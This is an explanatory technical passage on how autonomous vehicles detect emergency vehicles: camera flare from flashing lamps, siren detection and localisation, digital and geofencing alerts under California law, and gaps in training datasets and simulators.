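Detection suffered more with some lamps and detectors than with others. The researchers tested 14 flash patterns, seven from a blue lamp unit and seven from a red and blue one. With the blue unit, Faster R-CNN lost few detections even at a threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue unit, 20% of its scores were below 0.4. Three tracking programs, which link detections from one frame to the next and so might be expected to bridge a gap of a few frames, did not make up for the losses.

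Darkness made the effect worse. The researchers placed a smartphone five metres from a Ford Fiesta with lights on its roof and filmed it ten times as daylight faded. With the lights on, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence score fell from 0.95 in the brightest conditions to 0.59 in complete darkness. With the lights off, its confidence stayed high in the dark, so darkness alone was not the cause. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5, so the danger depends heavily on the equipment.

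In separate tests in the dark, longer exposures widened the swings and higher sensor sensitivity reduced them. Raising the frame rate from 24 to 120 frames a second made no difference.

At night, a lamp becomes easier to find, but the vehicle under it may become harder to find. A camera-only system that first finds vehicles and then checks them for lamps could therefore miss an ambulance because it fails to detect the vehicle. The Valencia system avoids this by looking for the lamp itself, and Aurora's gets its vehicle positions from a separate tracking system on a fleet that carries lidar.

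Feldman and colleagues also built a countermeasure called Caracetamol. One network removes the flare from the image, and a retrained copy of the detector processes the result. The original detector processes the untouched image, and a final step combines both sets of detections. Real night images of active emergency vehicles were scarce, so the researchers added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night scenes for the retraining. They tested the components on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles. The table gives each detector's average confidence when it found cars.

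| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both | Share of scores above 0.5, original to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 51% to 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 71% to 95% |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 47% to 56% |

Flare removal alone did not raise average confidence for any of the three detectors. For Faster R-CNN, nearly all of the improvement came from retraining, which suggests its original training had not prepared it for cars with flashing lights. YOLOv3 needed both flare removal and retraining, and SSD improved only modestly even with both. Four existing flare-removal methods did no better, with average confidence below 0.6.

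Caracetamol is fast enough to be practical, at least on the desktop graphics processors used in the tests. Removing flare added about 5 milliseconds per image, and Caracetamol and YOLOv3 together processed 38 to 50 images a second. The study measured the detector's confidence but did not measure false detections. Retraining that makes a detector more confident about real cars could also make it more confident that other things are cars, and a driverless car might then brake for them.

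The researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors or to footage from the crashes, and they acknowledge that their results do not show that flashing lights caused any particular crash. The results also do not show how a complete commercial system would behave. Such a system has its own detectors, trained on road scenes, and may combine several cameras or other sensors before making a decision. According to a review cited in the study, errors in one component need not lead to a collision.

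NHTSA told the researchers it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This is evidence from outside the laboratory that such failures occur, but it does not identify flare as the cause. Tesla replied that its reward programme for reported security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. It did not comment on the finding.

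### Published sensor sets

Waymo's sixth-generation system, which entered fully autonomous service in 2026, combines cameras, lidar and radar with microphones. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, as part of a wider shift among carmakers towards vision without radar. Feldman and colleagues give this shift as a reason for their study. The Valencia test car also relies on cameras alone, but it only alerts a driver.

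| | Waymo, sixth generation | Tesla Model 3, 2023 car | Valencia test car, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 13 | Several; the front one recorded 1,280 × 960 pixels | 4 |
| Lidar | 4 | None | None |
| Radar | 6 | None | None |
| Purpose | Driving without a person | Assisting a driver | Alerting a driver |

The number of cameras alone is a poor guide to how well a car can recognise a lamp. Waymo says its new image sensor has a resolution of 17 megapixels, about 14 times that of the Tesla recording. If both cameras had the same field of view, a lamp would cover the same number of pixels in Waymo's image from almost four times as far away. Waymo also says its cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while emergency lights shine directly at them. If so, they should be less affected by the flare that Feldman and colleagues describe, but Waymo's announcement contains no measurements to support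 the claim.

### Whether cameras are enough

One argument for relying on cameras is that lidar and radar cannot detect whether warning lamps are lit, so even a car with these sensors needs cameras to recognise an active ambulance by sight. The Valencia results suggest that ordinary wide-angle cameras can do this at close range, and better at night than by day. The gains for Faster R-CNN suggest that better cameras and more suitable training could extend the range and reduce the effect of flare. This would cost less than fitting every car with lidar.

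Extra sensors have not always prevented failures either. Feldman and colleagues ask why the radar in some of the crashed Teslas did not detect the parked emergency vehicles. A likely reason is that many driver-assistance systems ignore radar reflections from stationary objects, because road signs and bridges reflect radar too.

Waymo takes the opposite view and argues that a car should not rely on cameras alone. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can measure an ambulance's shape and distance in the dark, and flare in a camera lens does not affect those measurements. The Valencia system estimates the direction of a lamp to within about 3 degrees but does not report its distance, and a car needs both to decide when and where to pull over. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it designs its own lidar, but the physical differences between the sensors are not in doubt.

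The two sides are partly answering different questions. A driverless car needs cameras to see whether an emergency vehicle is on call, and in clear conditions cameras may well be enough. Tracking that vehicle through glare, dirt or snow is harder, and lidar and radar have a clear advantage there in principle. None of these studies measured that advantage by driving past the same flashing ambulance with and without lidar.

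## Hearing sirens and receiving digital alerts

An ambulance in a side street may stay hidden behind a building until it is almost at the junction. Its siren can reach other road users much earlier, because sound bends around obstacles that block light. If the ambulance is travelling at 15 metres per second and comes into view 30 metres from the junction, a car that relies on cameras has two seconds' notice. A car that detects the siren when the ambulance is 100 metres from the junction has almost seven seconds.

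A car without microphones gets none of this extra time, because it can't detect an ambulance in a side street until the ambulance comes into view. In *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026) argue that cars should use sound much more widely. Human drivers rely on sirens, horns and shouts to judge risk, and a car often can't infer these sounds from images. However, large driving datasets rarely include sound, and the researchers' own experiments dealt with speech and gestures rather than sirens.

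### How software recognises a siren

A siren stands out from most street noise because its pitch changes in a regular pattern. Some sirens sweep up and down, and others alternate between two notes. A microphone only records changes in air pressure, tens of thousands of times a second, so software has to work out the pitch. John and Dabaja (2026), in *AVNet*, describe a common way of doing this, which turns the recording into a picture called a log-mel spectrogram:

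1. The software cuts the recording into short, overlapping windows. In AVNet, each window lasts about 46 milliseconds and a new one starts every 23 milliseconds.
2. A Fourier transform calculates how much energy each window contains at each frequency.
3. The software groups the frequencies into 128 bands spaced along the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch. A frequency of f hertz has the mel value 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700). The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, but the step from 5,000 to 5,100 hertz covers only about 20, so the picture shows low pitches in more detail.
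4. The software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. In open air, a siren at twice the distance arrives with a quarter of the power. The logarithm turns this into the same subtraction in every band, so the siren's pattern gets fainter but keeps its shape.

The finished picture has time along one axis and pitch along the other. A sweeping siren appears as a line that rises and falls, and a two-tone siren as one that jumps between two levels. A classifier, usually a neural network trained on labelled recordings, then estimates the probability that the picture contains a siren.

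The classifier needs enough sound to recognise the siren's pattern, but the siren can move a long way during a long sample. If it is moving at 20 metres per second relative to the car, it covers 30 metres in a 1.5-second sample, so its direction and distance change during the sample. Sun and colleagues, who built Baidu's siren detector, tried samples of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds and got the best overall results with 0.5 seconds.

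Their system also filters out sound below 500 hertz and above 1,800 hertz, where sirens are less likely to be. A filter like this can limit a detector to one country's sirens. Sweeping sirens are typical of the United States, while many European services use two-tone sirens. If the lower note of a two-tone siren were 400 hertz, this filter would remove that note and leave only its overtones. A classifier trained only on sweeping sirens might also fail to recognise the alternating pattern. A company that moves into a new country would therefore need local recordings, and perhaps a different filter.

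### Finding the direction of a siren

A siren to the right of a car reaches a microphone on the right side of the roof slightly before one on the left. If the siren is far away compared with the distance between the microphones, its direction follows from

sin θ = c × t / d

where θ is the angle from straight ahead, c is the speed of sound (about 343 metres per second), t is the delay and d is the distance between the microphones. Suppose the microphones are 1 metre apart and the delay is 1.5 milliseconds. The sound has travelled 343 × 0.0015 = 0.51 metres further to reach the left microphone, so sin θ is 0.51 and the siren is about 31° to the right.

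A siren 31° to the right of directly behind the car would produce the same delay. A third microphone that is out of line with the other two can resolve this ambiguity.

The method depends on precise timing. In *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026) measured errors of about 0.17 milliseconds in the arrival times of sharp bangs at a van's microphones. An error that large in the delay would change the angle in the example by about 4°. If the microphones were only 10 centimetres apart, the whole delay would be 0.15 milliseconds, less than the error.

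Wider microphone spacing helps, but it makes the direction of a steady tone ambiguous. A 1,000-hertz tone repeats every millisecond, so the two recordings in the example match at a delay of 0.5 milliseconds as well as at 1.5. The shorter delay would place the siren 10° from straight ahead. A siren's changing pitch helps resolve the ambiguity, because only the true delay makes the recordings match at every pitch. However, the pitch may not change much in half a second. Adding microphones at other spacings also helps.

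Seegert and colleagues' van had eight microphones up to 4.9 metres apart, in pairs near its four corners. To find the microphones' exact positions, the researchers burst 80 balloons around the van, though twelve well-spread ones would have been enough. The van's lidar located each balloon, and software calculated the microphones' positions from when each bang arrived.

The researchers then carried a loudspeaker past the parked van at a distance of 6 to 10 metres. The software estimated the loudspeaker's direction with a median error of 1.9°, and 98% of estimates were within 10°. When the researchers repeated the calculation with a 1-centimetre error in each microphone's position, the median error rose to 5.5°. A small knock to the bodywork could therefore make the estimates less accurate even if every microphone still worked.

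This was an easier test than a siren in traffic. The van stood still, and the nearby loudspeaker played noise containing many frequencies at once, which avoids the ambiguity of a steady tone.

### Echoes, wind and moving vehicles

A car's body can block the direct path of sound to its microphones. The van blocked the straight path between balloon and microphone in 319 of 640 cases, and the sound that bent around it travelled about 12 centimetres further on average. With microphones 1 metre apart, failing to correct for a detour of that length would make a siren straight ahead seem to be 7° to one side. In the loudspeaker test, the researchers used only the four front microphones because the front and rear timings were often inconsistent with each other.

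Buildings cause larger errors. Seegert and colleagues found that even on open ground, an echo could be louder than the direct sound. Their software dealt with this by looking for the first sound to arrive, which works for a bang. But a siren is continuous, so an echo that travels 20 metres further and arrives 58 milliseconds later overlaps with the direct sound. If a corner building blocks the direct path, most of the sound may reach the car by reflecting off the front of the building opposite. The car could then measure the echo's direction accurately but expect the ambulance from the wrong side.

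Wind and tyre noise increase with the car's speed. Sun and colleagues put their microphones at the rear of the roof as a compromise between sound quality and wind noise. They also recorded from moving cars, because recordings from a parked car contain too little wind noise.

In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a car could locate other vehicles by their ordinary sound, without sirens. They fitted 32 microphones to the roof of a car and recorded in Delft, in the Netherlands, with the car parked and moving at 10, 30 and 50 kilometres per hour. A neural network was given a tenth of a second of sound and the car's speed, and had to locate every moving vehicle within 30 metres. A location counted as correct if it was within 5° and 5 metres of the true one.

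The network achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 46.0% out of a possible 100%. The score was 47.5% with the car parked, 43.1% at 30 kilometres per hour and 36.7% at 50. At 10 kilometres per hour it was 57.4%, but that result came from only two short scenes. The recordings at each speed came from different scenes, so noise may not explain the whole decline. With only 16 microphones, the best arrangement scored 41.7%.

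A siren is much louder than tyres or an engine, so a car should detect one more easily and from farther away. The Delft results therefore can't be used to predict how often a car would miss a siren, but they suggest that a detector tested on a parked car may perform worse at speed.

A siren's pitch also changes as the siren and the car get closer together or farther apart, which is called the Doppler shift. If an ambulance approaches a stationary car at 25 metres per second, its 1,000-hertz siren arrives at about 1,079 hertz, then at about 932 hertz once the ambulance has passed. An ambulance following a car at the same speed produces no shift. The shift depends on relative speed, so Sun and colleagues are mistaken when they suggest that it lowers a siren's frequency as its distance increases.

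In principle, a car could use the Doppler shift to tell whether an ambulance is approaching. But a sweeping siren changes pitch by far more than the Doppler shift does, so a single note is not enough. The software would have to compare the siren's highest and lowest notes with those of a known siren, or wait for the drop in pitch as the ambulance passes, which is too late to be useful.

### Why distance is hard to judge

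A siren's loudness is a poor guide to its distance. In open air, doubling the distance lowers its sound level by about 6 decibels. A siren that is 6 decibels more powerful is therefore about as loud from twice as far away, and a building between the siren and the car can make a nearby siren seem distant.

A car could also estimate how far away a siren is by comparing the siren's direction from two points on its body. If a siren is 50 metres to one side, its directions from two points 4.9 metres apart differ by 5.6°. At 100 metres they differ by 2.8°. To distinguish the two distances, the car would have to detect a change of less than 3°, which is not much larger than the typical error in estimating the direction of a loudspeaker less than 10 metres from a parked van. The Delft network's distance errors also grew with distance, even within its 30-metre range.

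### Tests with sirens

In 2021, Sun and colleagues studied a system that detects a siren and estimates both its direction and distance. They fitted a siren to a second car whose position they knew to within centimetres, so software could label the recordings automatically. The two cars drove in the same direction, in opposite directions and on crossing roads. The researchers recorded 20 hours with the siren on and 10 hours without it, and used recordings from different days for training and testing. The table gives results for some of the distances.

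| Distance to siren | Siren samples detected | Mean direction error | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 100% | 24° | 6 m |
| 20–30 m | 99.6% | 14° | 10 m |
| 40–50 m | 98.5% | 26° | 11 m |
| 60–70 m | 96.0% | 36° | 11 m |
| 80–90 m | 95.4% | 52° | 24 m |
| 90–100 m | 95.2% | 59° | 34 m |

At 90 to 100 metres, the system still detected 95% of the siren samples but estimated their direction poorly. Its mean error was 59°, compared with 90° for random guessing. Even at 45 metres, an error of 26° puts the siren about 20 metres to one side of its true position. An ambulance on the car's own street could then appear to be inside a building or on a side road. At very short range the error was larger than at 20 to 30 metres, because the siren's direction can change a lot within half a second.

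In the example of the ambulance in a side street, the car would therefore probably detect the siren nearly seven seconds ahead without identifying which street it was in. The car could slow down and stay out of the junction, then choose where to pull over once it had a better estimate of the siren's location.

The table leaves out false alarms because the paper gives no separate figure for them, but the detector's overall accuracy of 94.4% allows a rough estimate. Judging by the amount of data, about 60% of the test samples contained a siren. If the system detected 98% of those, it must have raised a false alarm in roughly one in ten of the remaining samples. If 1 in 1,000 encounters involved an active emergency vehicle, a 10% false alarm rate would make a single alarm too unreliable to act on. A car would need several alarms in a row before it stopped, which would use up some of the time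 gained by hearing the siren early. Accuracy was also lower, at about 89%, when one network handled all three tasks.

John and Dabaja tested whether adding video to sound improves recognition. They used real recordings rather than simulated sound, taken from ten-second YouTube clips in AudioSet, Google's collection of labelled sounds. Their model, AVNet, had to classify each clip as an ambulance, fire engine, police car or ordinary road. They trained it on about 2,500 clips and tested it on 281.

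| Class | Test clips | Correct from sound | Correct from video | Correct from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 61 | 34.4% | 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Fire engine | 70 | 65.7% | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Police car | 74 | 64.9% | 54.1% | 78.4% |
| Ordinary road | 76 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 65.8% |
| All | 281 | 56.2% | 51.6% | 66.6% |

AVNet compares each video frame with the sound from the same second. This improved recognition of ambulances most. John and Dabaja explain that an ambulance looks much like a large white van in their coarse video, and that its siren overlaps in pitch with a fire engine's. The video had only one frame a second, each 64 by 64 pixels, so it could hardly show a lamp flashing. Fire engines were easier to recognise from sound alone than from sound and video together, so adding a second source can also make a system worse.

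Some of these mistakes wouldn't matter on the road, since a car that mistakes an ambulance for a police car should still yield. But AVNet also raised far too many false alarms for a driverless car. It labelled 26 of the 76 ordinary road clips as emergency vehicles when using sound and video together, and 33 when using sound alone.

The reported results are probably also a little too high, because John and Dabaja saved the version of the network that did best on the test clips and then reported its score on those same clips. But they trained a small network from scratch on few examples, and they expect a larger, pre-trained one to do better. The network can run without sound or without video, but the combined results come from clips with both.

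Only two of the four experiments used sirens, and only Sun and colleagues recorded them from a moving car.

| Study | Sirens tested | Sound used | Recording conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Siren on a second car | Eight microphone channels on a moving car |
| John and Dabaja | Yes | Sirens and road noise in online videos | Various recording devices |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Ordinary vehicle sound | 32 microphones on a parked or moving car |
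| Seegert and colleagues | No | Balloon bursts and loudspeaker noise | Eight microphones on a parked van |

### Waymo's external microphones

Waymo calls its external microphones "external audio receivers", or EARs. In 2017, it was still teaching its software to work out which direction a siren was coming from. Waymo says the software in its sixth-generation cars can often detect a siren and identify its direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view. The microphones sit around the roof dome to help locate sounds and reduce wind noise. They also pick up the warning sounds at railway crossings.

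Waymo's announcement gives no detection range, error rate or test conditions, so its claim can't be compared with Sun and colleagues' results. The claim is plausible for a siren around a corner, because even Baidu's inexpensive microphones detected most siren samples at 100 metres. Working out which way the siren is moving is harder, because it requires several reasonably accurate estimates of the siren's position.

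### Alerts from emergency vehicles and dispatchers

Emergency services can use a digital alert to tell a driverless car that a vehicle is responding to a call, so the car doesn't have to recognise a siren or flashing light. An ambulance could broadcast its position, speed and direction by radio to nearby cars, or send these details over the mobile network to the company that runs the driverless cars. A dispatcher could also send them from a control room.

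A digital alert lets a car tell an ambulance on an emergency call from a white van even when both are out of sight. It works in heavy traffic noise and when the camera lens is dirty. It can also cover an ambulance that has its lights on but its siren off, which microphones would miss.

The main weakness of digital alerts is that both vehicles need the equipment. If 60% of ambulances can send alerts and 70% of cars can receive them, and the two are independent, the system works in only 42% of encounters. A robotaxi company can equip its whole fleet but has no control over the ambulances, some of which may come from a neighbouring county with no transmitters. Alerts sent over the mobile network also fail where there is no signal. The absence of an alert therefore doesn't mean there is no ambulance, so the car still needs its cameras and microphones.

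Delay is another problem. If an ambulance is travelling at 20 metres per second and its reported position is three seconds old, the ambulance is now 60 metres from that position. The car can correct for this using the ambulance's speed and direction, but not if the ambulance has turned in the meantime.

### California's emergency geofencing messages

California has introduced a different kind of alert, which tells driverless cars to keep out of an area. It comes from Assemblymember Phil Ting's bill AB 1777, which the governor signed in September 2024. The rules are in section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, available in full on FindLaw. According to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks technology regulation, the state's regulations on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026.

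An emergency geofencing message directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. Dispatchers, police officers and first responders can send one. An agency that wants to use the system first notifies the company, which has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. To send a message, an official gives the company a location, such as a street address, an intersection or coordinates, and states how long the cars should stay away. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, and the official can extend the closure.

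These messages suit an emergency that stays in one place, such as a building fire. If firefighters have laid hoses across a street, the cars can stay away without having to recognise the hoses or the fire engines. A message sent early enough could keep them out before the street fills up.

These messages are much less useful for an ambulance on its way to a call. An ambulance travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so it may have passed the car before the company has to act. Each message also covers a fixed area, while the ambulance needs a clear path that moves with it. Even at a fire, a car that is told to leave may meet fire engines coming the other way, and it must still recognise them and yield.

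The law gives the company two minutes to send its instruction but sets no deadline for the cars to have left the area. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, originally proposed a stricter rule. Its draft prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that had sent the message reopened it (California DMV, 2025). Some commenters objected that this went beyond the law. The department agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and changed the definition, so that a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area for the stated time.

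The public announcement was stricter than this definition. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars may not enter the area during the incident, and any already inside must leave. The DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. If a company sends the instruction on time but one of its cars stays in the area, the company could argue that it has complied with section 38751, even though the car's presence is a violation under the announcement.

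Coverage also depends on the agencies, because the law allows officials to send messages but doesn't require them to. The law applies only to vehicles that operate without a human operator inside, so it excludes cars with a driver-assistance system and a person at the wheel.

Section 38751 provides a more direct remedy when a car is already in the way. Companies must run a telephone line for emergency services and fit most driverless vehicles, but not heavy goods vehicles, with a two-way voice link. A remote operator must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as instructed or let an official move it. An ambulance crew stuck behind a driverless car could therefore wait 30 seconds for an answer, then longer while they explain the problem and the operator moves the car.

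## How training data and simulation leave emergency vehicles out

Cameras and microphones can register a flashing lamp or a siren, but a car's software has to learn what these signals mean. It learns from recorded drives that people have labelled and from simulated traffic. Active emergency vehicles are rare in the recordings and may be missing from the simulation.

### Emergency vehicles in labelled recordings

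Engineers train perception software on recordings in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it, for example as a car or a pedestrian. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes nuScenes as one of the most widely used driving datasets. It has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and labelled every half-second. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues picked these scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving and looked for rare things such as ambulances (*nuScenes*, 2019).

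Even so, ambulances are the rarest of the 23 classes in nuScenes. *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card, reproduces the published counts for about 1.17 million of the dataset's 1.4 million boxes. The last column of the table below shows what happens to each label in the dataset's standard detection test.

| Label | Boxes | Share of boxes | Class in the detection test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 42.3% | Car |
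| Truck | 88,519 | 7.6% | Truck |
| Construction vehicle | 14,671 | 1.3% | Construction vehicle |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.06% | Pedestrian |
| Police car | 638 | 0.05% | None |
| Ambulance | 49 | 0.004% | None |

Objects are labelled twice a second, so 49 boxes amount to about 25 seconds of one ambulance in view. They could come from as few as two vehicles, because a vehicle that stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes. Each ambulance box contains 45 lidar points on average, compared with 77 for a car and 179 for a truck, which suggests the ambulances were mostly far away or partly hidden.

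nuScenes has no class for fire engines, so annotators presumably labelled any they saw as trucks. For vehicles, the labels also record whether they are moving, stopped or parked, but not whether their emergency lights are on. A network trained on these labels could at best learn to recognise an ambulance, not an active one.

Caesar and colleagues removed classes with fewer than 10,000 labels from the detection test, so it has no class for ambulances or police cars. This was reasonable for a test, because the score is an average over ten classes. An eleventh class for ambulances would have made up 9% of the score and depended on a handful of vehicles. But researchers who train a detector for this test also adopt its list of classes, so their detector cannot label a vehicle as an ambulance.

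### What merging and dropping classes does

During training, software compares a network's output with the label and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If an ambulance is labelled "car", its correct output is the same as a saloon's. Nothing in training then favours detecting the lamps or lettering, so the network may discard them even though the camera recorded them. This is a form of state aliasing, in which a system represents different situations as the same.

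Researchers have merged the classes in this way. nuImages, a set of labelled still images from the same project, has a class for emergency vehicles, but *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) and *SalienDet* (2023) both describe experiments that count these vehicles as cars. In the backbone study, the merged class has 202,947 training examples, and no label distinguishes the emergency vehicles among them. *SalienDet* tests the detection of unfamiliar objects. In one of its experiments, only cars and pedestrians are treated as familiar, so an ambulance, counted as a car, is familiar too.

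The effect of dropping the class depends on what engineers do with the unlabelled vehicles. If they leave these vehicles out of the training calculation, the network gets no correction and will probably report an ambulance as a van or truck. If they treat everything without a label as background, training penalises the network for detecting the ambulance at all, though with only 49 boxes the effect would be small.

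A merged label is less of a problem for a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, because it can learn from what the human driver did. nuScenes includes the test cars' speed and steering, so the data would show whether the driver pulled over, but two or three ambulances are far too few to learn from.

### Datasets with more detailed labels

Other researchers have kept the distinction. *EMT* (2025) describes a driving dataset with one class for ambulances, police cars and fire engines that have red and blue flashing lights. The class excludes road maintenance vehicles with yellow lights. *CAR* (2021) proposes labels for Cityscapes, a collection of street images, that record a vehicle's type separately from the state of its lights. In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) searched eleven existing datasets for 90 kinds of rare object and scene.

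| Dataset | Vehicle types | Label for active emergency lights |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Ambulance, police car | No |
| *EMT* | One class for all emergency vehicles | No separate label described |
| *CAR* | Police, ambulance, fire | Yes |
| SearchAD | Medical, fire and police vehicles, police motorcycle | Yes, separate from amber lights |
| Aurora's own recordings | Police, ambulance, fire | Yes, with the state of the lamp in each frame |

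Aurora's labels are the most useful of these for recognising active vehicles. Fan and colleagues collected recordings of about 12,000 vehicles, each up to 25 seconds long. Annotators first chose the vehicle's type. If it was an emergency vehicle, they watched the sequence to decide whether it was active, and marked whether a lamp was lit in each active frame. They could therefore label a vehicle "active" even in frames where its lamps were briefly dark, which someone labelling a single photograph can't do.

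Embacher and colleagues' work suggests that many rare vehicles already appear in the recordings but are unlabelled. Annotators spent eight months on 423,798 images at more than a minute each, or over 7,000 hours in total. One of the eleven datasets, Mapillary Sign, originally had labels only for traffic signs. The annotators found all 90 rare classes in it, including active emergency lights. They found 80 of the 90 in BDD100K, which had 12 classes of its own.

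Developers could look for emergency vehicles in their existing recordings before they collect new ones. Reviewing every image by hand is slow, so Embacher and colleagues tested programs that search images from a description or from example pictures. The best program scored an average of 14.3% across 90 object classes, where 100% would mean that every relevant image ranked ahead of every irrelevant one. One program scored 13.5% for the largest third of objects but only 1.5% for the smallest third, so it would probably miss most distant ambulances. Additional training improved the results considerably, but the researchers still considered them unsatisfactory.

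The programs also had trouble identifying the state of an object. Searches for a vehicle with an open boot often returned vehicles with a large boot, whether or not it was open. A search for ambulances with their lights on could similarly return parked ones.

Waymo's public datasets have different limits. Caesar and colleagues list only four classes for the 2019 Waymo Open Dataset. Their comparison covers only datasets that label cars, pedestrians and bicycles, so at most one class is left for everything else. In 2025 Waymo released another dataset, for training single networks that handle the whole driving task, and deliberately included rare scenarios. According to Embacher and colleagues, its labels mainly describe whole scenarios instead of individual objects. Such a label could help a planner learn how to behave around an ambulance, but it doesn't give a detector the ambulance's location.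 Waymo also filtered the scenes, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how common emergency vehicles are in ordinary traffic.

### Recordings without sound

Caesar and colleagues list cameras, lidar, radar and positioning equipment on the nuScenes cars, but no microphones, so nothing in the dataset records whether a passing ambulance had its siren on. Greer and colleagues observe that sirens hidden from view are largely absent from the systems that cars use to sense their surroundings.

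Separate sound collections fill part of this gap. According to Google's *Emergency vehicle* page, AudioSet has 5,730 videos with emergency vehicle sounds, totalling 15.8 hours. Google checked ten at random and found all ten correctly labelled, though it warns that quality may be lower in the largest part of the collection. A network can learn from these clips what a siren sounds like, but not where the siren was in relation to a car, because the clips don't include that measurement.

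Large companies probably have more examples of emergency vehicles than these public datasets contain. Waymo recorded emergency vehicles with its own sensors at its 2017 test day in Arizona, and Aurora built its collection from its own fleet. Public data matter more for university researchers, smaller developers and the shared tests used to compare methods.

### Content gaps and appearance gaps

A simulator can supply as many ambulances as its designers want, but only if they include ambulances in it. A *content gap* exists when something that occurs on the road is missing from the simulator or too rare in it, as in a simulated city without ambulances. An *appearance gap* exists when something in the simulator looks or sounds different from its real counterpart, as when a simulated ambulance's lamps never cause flare in the camera.

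*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that simulators rely on approximations and can't reproduce the world exactly. It measures the mismatch in sensor readings as an average over real situations, which can hide a rare failure. Suppose a simulator is perfect except in the 1 encounter in 1,000 that involves an active emergency vehicle, and each mismatch counts as 1. The average mismatch is then only 0.001, even though the simulator hasn't prepared the car for any active emergency vehicle.

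Aljalbout and colleagues also define a performance gap as the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and how well it does in reality. They say the aim of moving a policy from simulation to reality is to make this gap small. Taken literally, that aim can favour a car that drives worse, so engineers also need to look at performance on the road. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a failure to yield does 100 units of harm and a needless stop does 1. A car that always drives on does an average of 0 units of harm in a simulator without ambulances and 0.1 on the road, a gap of 0.1. A car that always stops does an average of 1 unit in the simulator and 0.999 on the road. Its gap is only 0.001, but it drives terribly in both places.

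In *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025) trace the differences between simulation and the real world to four parts of a simulator: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds and what the agent is rewarded for. They warn that designers who work out the rewards in a convenient simulator may leave out cases that occur in the real world.

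Adding an ambulance requires changes to at least three of these parts. The simulator needs a vehicle with lamps and a siren that the car can observe, traffic that makes way for it, and a penalty for blocking it. If designers add only the vehicle, the car will learn to treat it like any other large van.

To help tell the two gaps apart, engineers can put the trained car in a simulated street with an active ambulance behind it. If the car doesn't yield, its training probably lacked suitable examples or a penalty for failing to yield, which is a content gap. If it yields in simulation but not in a similar real street, the cause is more likely an appearance gap or a faulty sensor.

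### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Statisticians distinguish several kinds. In the table, "description" means the car's representation of a situation.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each description occurs | The right action for each description | Rain is rarer in simulation than on the road |
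| Label shift | How often each action is the right one | What situations that call for a given action look like | Yielding is right in 1 encounter in 10 in simulation, but 1 in 1,000 on the road |
| Concept shift | The right action for a given description | Possibly how often each description occurs | "Large white vehicle" always calls for driving on in simulation, but sometimes for yielding on the road |

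For a car that cannot distinguish ambulances from vans, a simulator without ambulances produces a concept shift. Let s be the car's description and r the real situation behind it. The probability that the car should yield is

P(yield | s) = Σ P(yield | r) × P(r | s)

where the sum covers every real situation that matches the description. The law is the same in both worlds, so P(yield | r) does not change. It is 1 for an ambulance on call and 0 for a van. What changes is P(r | s), the mix of real situations behind the description. In the simulator, no large white vehicle is an ambulance on call, so the car should never yield to one. If 1 in 50 is on call on the road, the probability that it should yield rises from 0 to 2%.

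An observer who could see the real situations would call this a covariate shift, because the rule for each situation is the same and only how often each one occurs has changed. For the car it is a concept shift, because its description of a situation leaves out the siren and the lamps. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what the car can represent.

### Why reweighting simulated data does not help

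Engineers often correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples of conditions that are rarer in simulation than on the road. Each example's weight is the frequency of its conditions on the road divided by their frequency in simulation. If rain is three times as common on the road as in simulation, each rainy example counts three times.

Reweighting simulated encounters cannot add a kind of encounter that the simulation lacks. Suppose 40 of every 2,000 large white vehicles on the road are ambulances on call, but a simulation includes 2,000 encounters with large white vehicles and none of them are ambulances on call. Engineers can count each encounter once or fifty times, but the car is still rewarded for driving on in every one. To find the right weight for an ambulance, they would have to divide its share of encounters on the road by its share in the simulation, which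 is zero, and they would have no example to apply the weight to.

Adding a few ambulances to the simulation would change what the car learns if they were given extra weight. If 4 of the 2,000 simulated vehicles were ambulances on call, the average penalty for driving on would be 4 × 100 / 2,000 = 0.2, compared with 0.998 for stopping, so the car would still learn to drive on. If each ambulance counted ten times and each van slightly less than once, the penalty would be 2 for driving on and 0.98 for stopping, so the car would learn to stop. That is the better policy on the road if the car can't tell the vehicles apart.

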